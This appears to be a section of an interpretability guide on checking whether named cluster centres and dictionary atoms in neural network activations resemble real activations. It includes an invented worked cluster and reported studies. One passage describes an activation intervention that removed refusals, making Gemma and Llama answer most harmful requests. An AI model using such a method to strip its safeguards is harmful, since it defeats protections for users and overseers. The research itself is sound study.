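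A high score isn't necessarily a fault in an SAE either, because an atom is meant to represent part of an activation. In the earlier example with sparse features, every activation has ten equally strong features on. An atom that represents feature A perfectly has a cosine of only 0.32 with each activation that contains A, so it scores 0.68, which is worse than the TopK SAE's average. The score is therefore a poor test of whether an atom corresponds to a real feature, though it works well for checking whether an atom represents a whole activation.

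Fel and colleagues also tested whether atoms can detect objects. They made collages of four objects, such as gems or flowers, trained each method on a network's activations for these images, and checked whether some atom's weight could indicate the presence of each object. On DINOv2, RA-SAE was right 94% of the time and the TopK SAE 81%. The datasets had between 9 and 20 different objects, so if all objects are equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56–80% of the time. RA-SAE's lead is still substantial, and it supports using the atoms as directions.

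A researcher who needs atoms that match real activations could fill C with selected activations instead of k-means centres, and allow each atom to use only one of them. The out-of-distribution score would then be 0, as it is for some forms of matrix factorisation that pick their atoms from the data. The dictionary would probably reconstruct activations less accurately. When Fel and colleagues compared ways of choosing C, including outlier detection and a search for extreme points, k-means gave the best results.

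### Centres with local directions

Researchers can also keep the mean and describe how the members vary around it. Shafran and colleagues do this with a mixture of factor analysers, a type of Gaussian mixture that models an activation in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the region's centre, and the columns of Wₖ are ten directions in which its members vary most systematically. The ten numbers in z measure how far an activation lies along each direction, and ε is noise that is independent in each dimension.

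The method starts with k-means centres and random directions. Training then adjusts these, along with the noise level and the relative sizes of the regions, to make the observed activations as probable as possible. To describe a new activation, the researcher calculates how probable it is under each region and finds its position along the directions of the most probable regions. In 1,000 dimensions, describing a region's centre and directions takes 11,000 numbers.

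A reader can then see a range of examples instead of a single average. For each direction, Shafran and colleagues look at the 12 texts furthest along it at either end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions in a region covering films separate genre-related themes, and those in a region covering the word "National" separate the contexts in which the word occurs. A reader learns much more about a region from a name such as "films" and the texts at these extremes than from its centre.

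The meaningful result is the ten-dimensional space as a whole. The individual directions have no special status, because rotating all ten within that space gives an equally good model.

How much the directions help depends on how much of the members' variance they hold. If ten directions hold half of a region's total variance of 1,000, adding an activation's position along them to the centre reduces the typical distance to that activation from 31.6 to 22.4. If the variance is instead spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, ten directions hold only 1% of it, and the distance barely changes. The model still records the remaining variance as noise, so a researcher can see that the centre is far from its members.

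The directions are also straight, so one region can describe only a short stretch of a curve well, but several neighbouring regions can cover a longer stretch. Shafran and colleagues found this kind of arrangement for broad concepts such as emotions, which span several regions with related meanings.

Regions can remain varied even in a large model of this kind. With 32,000 regions, most in Gemma-2-2B were narrow and tied to particular tokens, but most in Llama-3.1-8B still covered broad themes. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to help classify each region from 25 texts that had a high probability under it. As with names based on the nearest examples, these labels may describe the core of a region better than its edges.

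The centres work well as steering directions. In most of the settings Shafran and colleagues tested, steering towards a region's centre worked better than steering with SAE features, often by about a factor of two on a combined measure of fluency and relevance to the concept. These results don't show that the centre itself is realistic. To depict a region, a researcher can use the model to find real activations at several positions within it and show those.

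### Comparing the alternatives

Only medoids, hubs and exemplars are certain to be activations the network produced. The other methods return synthetic vectors, which may be better summaries or directions.

| Method | What it returns | Is it a real activation? | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medoid | The member closest to the others | Yes | Includes that member's own peculiarities; full k-medoids clustering is slow |
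| Hub | A member that is a near neighbour of many others | Yes | Same peculiarities as a medoid; requires a neighbour search |
| Exemplar Partitioning | The first activation to arrive in each region | Yes | Depends on the order of the data; may be far from other members |
| K-modes and Laplacian K-modes | An average weighted towards a dense area | No, but it can be close to several | Depends on σ; may return the mean or a single member in high dimensions |
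| RA-SAE | Weighted averages of k-means centres, plus a small correction | No | The constraint doesn't rule out averaging artefacts; some atoms are near-duplicates |
| Mixture of factor analysers | A mean with ten directions of variation | No | Larger model; ten straight directions may miss much of the variation |

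## How should one check that a named centre reflects real activations?

The right checks for a centre depend on what a researcher claims about it. The researcher therefore starts by writing down whether they claim the centre is a summary, a direction or a depiction, along with any name they give it. They then choose among six checks.

| Check | What it finds out | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | Whether the centre could pass for a member | Adapted from a published test for image models |
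| Spread | How far the members scatter, and whether they form several groups | Coherence is published; the group test is a combination of standard steps |
| Null comparison | Whether data without the supposed pattern give the same result | Published |
| Stability | Whether the centre reappears in other runs | Published, except for the comparison of members |
| Naming | Whether the name fits the whole cluster | Published for SAE features, adapted to clusters |
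| Causal use | Whether the network treats the centre like a member | Patching is published; the comparison with the medoid and random members follows from the geometry |

All six checks work best with data that wasn't used in the clustering. The researcher should set aside whole documents or images before clustering and assign their activations to the nearest centres afterwards. Setting aside single activations isn't enough, because neighbouring tokens share a context.

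### An invented cluster

The following invented cluster shows how to read each check. Its distances come from the formulas for the earlier 1,000-dimension example, and its other results are made up.

A researcher subtracts the overall mean from a language model's activations and sorts them into 500 clusters. One cluster has 1,000 members from the clustered documents and another 1,000 from documents set aside. Its centre has length 10 and its spread is 1,000. In 80% of the members, a word such as "shall" or "must" imposes a duty in a contract, and in the other 20% it gives an instruction in a manual or recipe. The researcher doesn't know this and names the cluster "legal obligations" because the 20 members nearest the centre all come from contracts.

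### Resemblance to real members

This check asks whether the centre would stand out among held-out members. The researcher uses 500 of them as a reference set and measures the typical distance from any vector v to that set:

T(v) = √(average of ‖v − r‖² over the reference members r)

The other 500 held-out members show which values are normal. If b of them have a value at least as low as the centre's, or at least as high, whichever count is smaller, then

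p = 2(b + 1) / (500 + 1)

A small p means the centre is unlike the members on this measure. The researcher repeats the test for the vector's length and its number of active features, using an SAE to count the latter.

| Measure | Middle 95% of members | Centre | Centre stretched to a member's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 31.6–34.8 | 10 | 33.2 |
| Typical distance to the reference set | 43.7–45.9 | 31.6 | 39.2 |
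| Active features (made up) | 38–75 | 12 | 31 |

No cluster member is as extreme as the centre on any of the three measures, so p = 0.004 for each. Scaling up the centre corrects its length but not its distance, so one measure isn't enough.

The test must flag vectors that are too close to real data as well as those that are too far from it. An ordinary nearest-neighbour test flags only those that are too far, so it would rate the centre as more realistic than the members themselves. The centre is 31.6 from a typical member, while two members are typically 44.7 apart. The centre's nearest reference member is about 29 away, compared with about 42 for a member's nearest neighbour. A cosine test has the same flaw, because the centre has a cosine of about 0.30 with a member and two members have about 0.09 with each other.

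The number of active features can also be wrong in either direction. In the earlier sparse-feature example, with 10 active features per member, the average has 1,000 if any value above zero counts, but only one if the SAE ignores values below 0.1. (With a TopK SAE the count is useless, because it is fixed in advance.)

The two-sided test has a precedent in work on image generators. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, wanted to explain why a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probability densities to pictures of house numbers, which it never generated. They suggest that the model behaves like a high-dimensional bell curve, which is densest at its mean but almost never produces a sample there. Their test flags inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. For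 a bell curve with variance σ² in each of d dimensions, the statistic for one input is

½ |d − ‖x − μ‖²/σ²|

The typicality test measures the gap between a point's negative log-likelihood and the model's entropy. In the 1,000-dimension Gaussian example, this gap is 500 for the mean and about 18 for an average member. Nalisnick and colleagues set the test's threshold by resampling validation data. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) uses a simpler p-value, the share of training samples that fall in the flagged zone. The original test's results varied a lot between types of image generator, so its success there doesn't guarantee that it works well for activations.

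Scores that reward a high cosine with real data need the same correction. For example, the out-of-distribution score for archetypal SAEs is 1 minus an atom's highest cosine with any real activation. Against the reference set, the invented centre scores about 0.6 and a held-out member about 0.8, so by this score the average is closer to the real data than a held-out real activation is. Reporting the score of held-out activations next to that of the atoms would reveal this problem. Fel and colleagues compare dictionary methods with one another but not with this baseline, so their low score of 0.060 could mean that the atoms are realistic or that they are good averages.

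*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, has a one-sided test too. It flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the mean μ exceeds 2:

D(v) = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance of the natural activations, so D measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. The mean has a D of 0. But the average of D² over the data equals the number of dimensions, so a typical activation in 1,000 dimensions has a D of about 31.6. Unless the library rescales D first, a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every natural activation but not the mean.

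D is still a useful measure because it prevents a few high-variance dimensions from deciding the result. It needs an upper and a lower limit, both taken from held-out members. When a cluster has too few members to estimate Σ, one can restrict D to the directions with the most variance, as Liu and Chen did with 200 directions.

A centre that fails this check may still be a good direction. When Liu and Chen set three distance measures to catch 90% of the harmful interventions in a small synthetic network, the measures also flagged 93–100% of the harmless ones. Passing the check doesn't prove that a centre is realistic either. A random vector with the right mean and covariance would usually pass, but in the earlier experiments GPT-2 reacted differently to such vectors than to real activations.

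When a picture or word list depicts the centre, the researcher should also apply the same method to held-out members and count how many give the centre's result. In the invented example, the logit lens puts "comply" first for the centre but for only 3 of the 500 members.

### Spread and hidden groups

Every named centre should come with its number of members, its spread and its coherence, c. Small clusters need a correction, because even unrelated vectors have some coherence by chance. The average cosine between two different members is

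(nc² − 1) / (n − 1)

Ten perpendicular unit vectors have a coherence of 0.32, slightly more than the 0.30 of the invented cluster. The formula gives 0 for the ten vectors and 0.09 for the cluster, which shows that only the cluster's members share a direction.

Coherence doesn't reveal whether the members form several groups. Running k-means again with two clusters doesn't settle this, since it would split a single cloud as well. A safer test has three steps:

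1. Find the direction in which the members vary most, using only the members from the clustered documents.
2. Measure where the held-out members fall along that direction.
3. Look for a gap, and compare it with what a single bell curve of the same variance would give.

In the invented cluster, 80% of the held-out members lie around +2 and 20% around −8. Only about 0.2% lie between −5 and −1, where a single bell curve would put about 30%. So the cluster contains two groups, although the separation between them accounts for only 1.6% of its spread. The researcher should repeat the test for several more directions and plot them in pairs, because a ring of activations may show no gap along any single line.

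The researcher could look at members from each side of the gap and would see that one group comes from contracts and the other from manuals and recipes. Separate clusters would allow more precise names, but their centres would be no more realistic, because the members would still be about 31.4 from the centre of their own group.

### Comparison with data that lack the pattern

A null comparison repeats the whole analysis, with the same preprocessing and the same number of clusters, on data that lack the supposed pattern. Three kinds of data are useful because each keeps something different:

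| Data | What they keep | What a better result on the real activations shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random points with the same mean and covariance | Correlations between dimensions | Structure beyond the covariance |
| Activations with each dimension shuffled separately | The values in each dimension, including extreme ones | Structure in how the dimensions combine |
| Activations from a network with random weights | The structure of the input text | Structure that comes from training |

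The random points need a good estimate of the covariance. Giglemiani and colleagues used 32,000 activations for GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions.

The researcher can compare any result, such as coherence or the share of variance explained on held-out activations, across the datasets. If all 500 clusters in the invented example resemble the one described, they explain about 9% of the variance. On the random points with matching covariance, 500 clusters could explain only about 1%, so the real activations do form groups, even though 9% is low. But if k-means explained 7% of the variance in the activations of a network with random weights, most of the grouping would come from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

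The researcher can then check whether this cluster also exists in the random network. If the random network has separate clusters for "shall" and "must" but none that combines different words for an obligation, a cluster in the trained network that combines them would be evidence of learning, while one containing only "shall" would not.

Rumbelow used two further comparisons when she studied how models group harmful and harmless prompts. Before instruction tuning, up to 23% of harmful prompts in Gemma and up to 53% in Llama fell into regions containing only harmful prompts. These shares dropped to almost nothing when she shuffled the harmful and harmless labels but left the regions unchanged. After instruction tuning, the shares reached 99–100% at the best layers. Clustering the prompts by their words and word pairs alone put only 27% of harmful prompts into purely harmful clusters, so vocabulary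 explains some of the separation, but not most of it.

### Stability between runs

To see whether a centre depends on a random starting point, the researcher runs the clustering several times with different seeds and matches the centres. Letting every centre choose its most similar partner doesn't work well, because several may choose the same one. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For two runs with k centres each,

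stability = (1/k) × the largest possible sum of cosines over all one-to-one pairings

Suppose centre A1 has a cosine of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, and centre A2 has a cosine of 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Taking the best pair first matches A1 to B1 and leaves A2 with B2, for a total cosine of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm matches A1 to B2 and A2 to B1, for a total of 1.65.

The average match matters more than the best one. When Fel and colleagues retrained a TopK SAE, the most similar pair of atoms from two runs had a cosine of 0.993, but the average over all matched pairs was only 0.542. Their version of the formula also lets an atom match the reverse of another atom. A researcher comparing cluster centres should not allow this, since opposite centres describe different activations.

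A researcher can predict a region's stability from a single run using Rumbelow's statistic, log₁₀(n c²), where n is the number of members in the region and c is their coherence. It rises with n because averaging more members reduces the noise in the mean, and with c because disagreement among members increases that noise. She built five dictionaries from differently ordered data at each of three distance thresholds, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. She matched the region means across runs with the Hungarian algorithm and averaged each region's cosines with its partners in the other four runs.

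| Predictor from one run | Rank correlation with stability |
|---|---|
| Coherence alone | 0.30–0.43 |
| Number of members alone | 0.62–0.65 |
| log₁₀(n c²) | 0.67–0.69 |

The combined statistic, at about 0.68, predicts stability fairly well, but most of its success comes from the number of members. The average matched cosine was 0.80–0.83 in the top fifth of regions and 0.59–0.62 in the bottom fifth, so even in the top fifth a mean typically turned by about 35° between runs. Rumbelow notes that the statistic ranks regions but doesn't predict the cosine itself, because the regions' boundaries also move when the order changes. She left out regions without a partner, which may make the results look somewhat better. The same numbers may not hold for k-means, although noise affects a mean in the same way.

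That effect is easy to estimate. For independent samples from the same cluster, the expected cosine between two means is roughly

R / (1 + R), where R = n c² / (1 − c²)

The invented cluster has a statistic of about 1.96 and an R of 100, so noise alone would leave a cosine of 0.99.

Two centres can have a high cosine even when their clusters have different members. Suppose that in two of four other runs, k-means separates the manuals and recipes from the contracts. The centre of the contracts cluster still has a cosine of 0.98 with the original centre, but the overlap between the two sets of members (the number in both divided by the number in at least one) falls to 0.8. Researchers should therefore report the overlap along with the cosine.

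A stable centre can also be misleading. The mean of a full ring of activations would be nearly the same in every run, yet it would lie in the empty middle. Stability also doesn't show that a centre's name is right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a feature can be reproducible even if its description is wrong.

### A name that fits the whole cluster

To test a name, the researcher writes it from one set of the cluster's members and checks whether it fits others. The members used for writing should cover the full range of distances from the centre. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that descriptions of SAE features scored significantly better when the examples came from the whole range of activation strengths instead of only the top. *Circuit Insights* (2025) suggests why. A feature may respond to several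 kinds of input, and a description based on the top examples reflects whichever kind dominates there. It therefore samples the whole range and clusters the samples before describing them.

The test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a good one to follow. One language model writes a description of a feature from examples, and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active in examples from separate articles. The test includes up to 50 active examples from across the activation range, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 harder examples in which a similar feature is active but this one isn't. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) also includes texts to which the feature responds too weakly to count as active.

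For a cluster, distance to the centre takes the place of activation strength. The researcher divides the held-out members into four equal groups by distance and draws a random sample from each, so that the average over the four groups reflects the whole cluster. Near-miss decoys can come from neighbouring clusters. They should include examples that use the cluster's typical words in other senses and examples that cover its typical topics without the supposed concept.

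A judge who doesn't know which texts are members then decides whether the name fits each marked token. The name "legal obligations" would do as follows in the invented cluster:

| Held-out members | Share that the name fits |
|---|---|
| Nearest quarter | 97% |
| Second quarter | 92% |
| Third quarter | 81% |
| Farthest quarter | 50% |

A test on only the 20 nearest members would have found no problem. After seeing these results, the researcher changes the name to "words that impose a duty". Because the new name is based on the test results, it needs to be tested on a fresh sample of members. If it fits about 96% of them at every distance from the centre, 1% of random texts and 6% of the decoys, which include "she must have left" and "the tenant may renew", it would be a much better name for the cluster.

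Decoys, which are similar texts that should not activate the feature, show whether a name is too broad, which members alone can't reveal. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* tests each proposed name on 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 decoys. For one feature, the first name described phrases about knowledge and technology, and the revised one identified informal French. If several names do equally well, the system reports them all, which would also be sensible for a cluster with several groups. *DECODE* (2026) collects three independent descriptions per feature and measures their agreement.

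A name may score well even when other names would score nearly as well. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, one description of a feature had an AUROC of 0.97, but descriptions of other features reached 0.92 on the same examples. The description was therefore accurate but barely distinctive. Across 12 tests, the correct descriptions beat those swapped in from other features 11 times, by an average of 0.17. Each test used only 24 video clips, which left an uncertainty of about ±0.2 in a single score, so trusting an individual name requires many more examples.

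The test can also leak the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined an automated tool that highlights tokens and asks a judge whether the highlights match the description. The tool always highlighted the same position in its negative examples, so a rule that ignored the description scored 0.978. Also, 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature had been used to write its description. Researchers can check for such leaks by removing the useful information and seeing whether performance falls to chance. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) does this for human judges by replacing the images that illustrate a feature with uninformative ones. For cluster names, researchers can give the judge a random name or none.

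Finally, the name should pass the test on a different collection of texts, because convincing names often failed on other datasets in the earlier work on BERT.

### Patching in the centre

In the causal check, one replaces a real activation with the centre, the medoid and many random cluster members in turn, and compares the outputs. The random members show how much the output normally varies. The medoid shows the effect of a real activation near the centre, but it is only one example. The comparison also needs controls, such as activations from a neighbouring cluster.

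In the invented example, the researcher uses 100 sentences such as "The tenant may repaint the kitchen" and replaces the activation of "may". The model then answers whether the tenant has to repaint the kitchen. All of these results are made up:

| Replacement for "may" | Average probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08 |
| 200 random members | 0.71 (middle 95%: 0.42–0.90) |
| Medoid | 0.66 |
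| Centre | 0.95 |
| Members of a neighbouring cluster for permissions | 0.10 |
| Random vectors with matching mean and covariance | 0.14 |

The centre changes the answer much more than the controls do, so the researcher can use it to steer the output. But its effect is also stronger than that of at least 97.5% of members, possibly because normalisation stretched the centre and so amplified what the members share. As with distance, a result can be too good to come from a realistic activation, so the researcher should compare it with both ends of the members' range.

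In a related comparison on real data, Rumbelow patched reconstructions from the 203 regions in her reconstruction test into Gemma-2-2B and scored how well they preserved the model's output distribution. The means scored 0.540 and the exemplars, which are real activations, scored 0.469. This supports using means as summaries but doesn't make them realistic. Each exemplar differs from the mean in its own way, and this can disturb the output more than the mean's lack of variation does.

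Her intervention on refusals illustrates the use of controls. At one layer, she replaced the part of each activation that lay along the averages for harmful prompts with the corresponding part of the average for harmless prompts. Gemma then answered 88% of 32 harmful requests and Llama answered 91%, compared with none before. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect in either model. She notes that this control is limited because the random directions may hold a smaller part of the activation. A fairer control would change the activation by the same distance as the intervention did.

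Researchers could also compare a centre with members using the method from the plateau experiments. Giglemiani and colleagues started from an activation in an early layer of GPT-2 small, moved it towards a random point in steps of 0.5, and counted the steps until the last layer's activation had changed by 20. A researcher could count the steps for a centre and for held-out members, then check whether the centre's count falls within the members' range. This only makes sense in a network where real activations have clear plateaus, and Gemma's may not.

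None of these comparisons shows that the network reaches its answer in the normal way. That claim needs the test for hidden pathways by Liu and Chen, which restricts later units to their natural range and calculates

lost share = max(0, sign(L) × (L − L′)) / (typical size of L)

L is the difference between the scores for the two possible answers after the intervention, and L′ is the same difference with the later units restricted. A value near 0 means that the decision doesn't rely on unusual activity in single units, but the test can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. To catch these, a variant first moves the activity in each later layer towards a pattern formed by its 30 nearest natural examples. On planted pathways of this kind, the variant reached an AUROC of 0.73–0.85 in both Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B. On the pronoun task, it reached only 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B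 and 0.57 in GPT-2, which is close to guessing. A centre that passes this test may therefore still not work through the normal mechanism.

### Claims and the evidence they need

The invented centre supports a direction for obligation, and its revised name is accurate. However, it does not depict real activations, so the researcher should show real members from both groups instead.

| Claim | Required evidence | Not enough on its own |
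|---|---|---|
| The activations lie around this centre | Spread, coherence and the test for several groups | A high share of explained variance |
| The network learned this group | Null comparisons, including a random network, and stability | A clear name |
| The centre detects a property | Scores on new inputs with near misses, compared with a simple word-based detector | Resemblance to members |
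| The centre changes the output | Patching or steering, with controls of equal size | A good detection score |
| The network normally works this way | The same, plus a test for hidden pathways | The expected output |
| The name describes the cluster | Held-out members at every distance, near misses and swapped names | The nearest examples |
| The centre depicts a pattern the network produces | The two-sided resemblance test, and real members that give the same picture or words | A high cosine with real data or a clear picture |

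A paper that names or draws cluster centres should report:

- the claim it makes about each centre, and how it scaled and filtered the activations;
- the number of clusters and random seeds, with matched cosines and the overlap of members;
- each centre's number of members, spread and coherence;
- the centre's length, distances and active features next to the ranges for held-out members;
- the results of the same analysis on the null datasets;
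- how it chose the examples for writing and testing names, with scores by distance from the centre;
- the effects of patching in the centre, the medoid and random members, if it makes a causal claim;
- several real members from different distances, beside every picture or word list.
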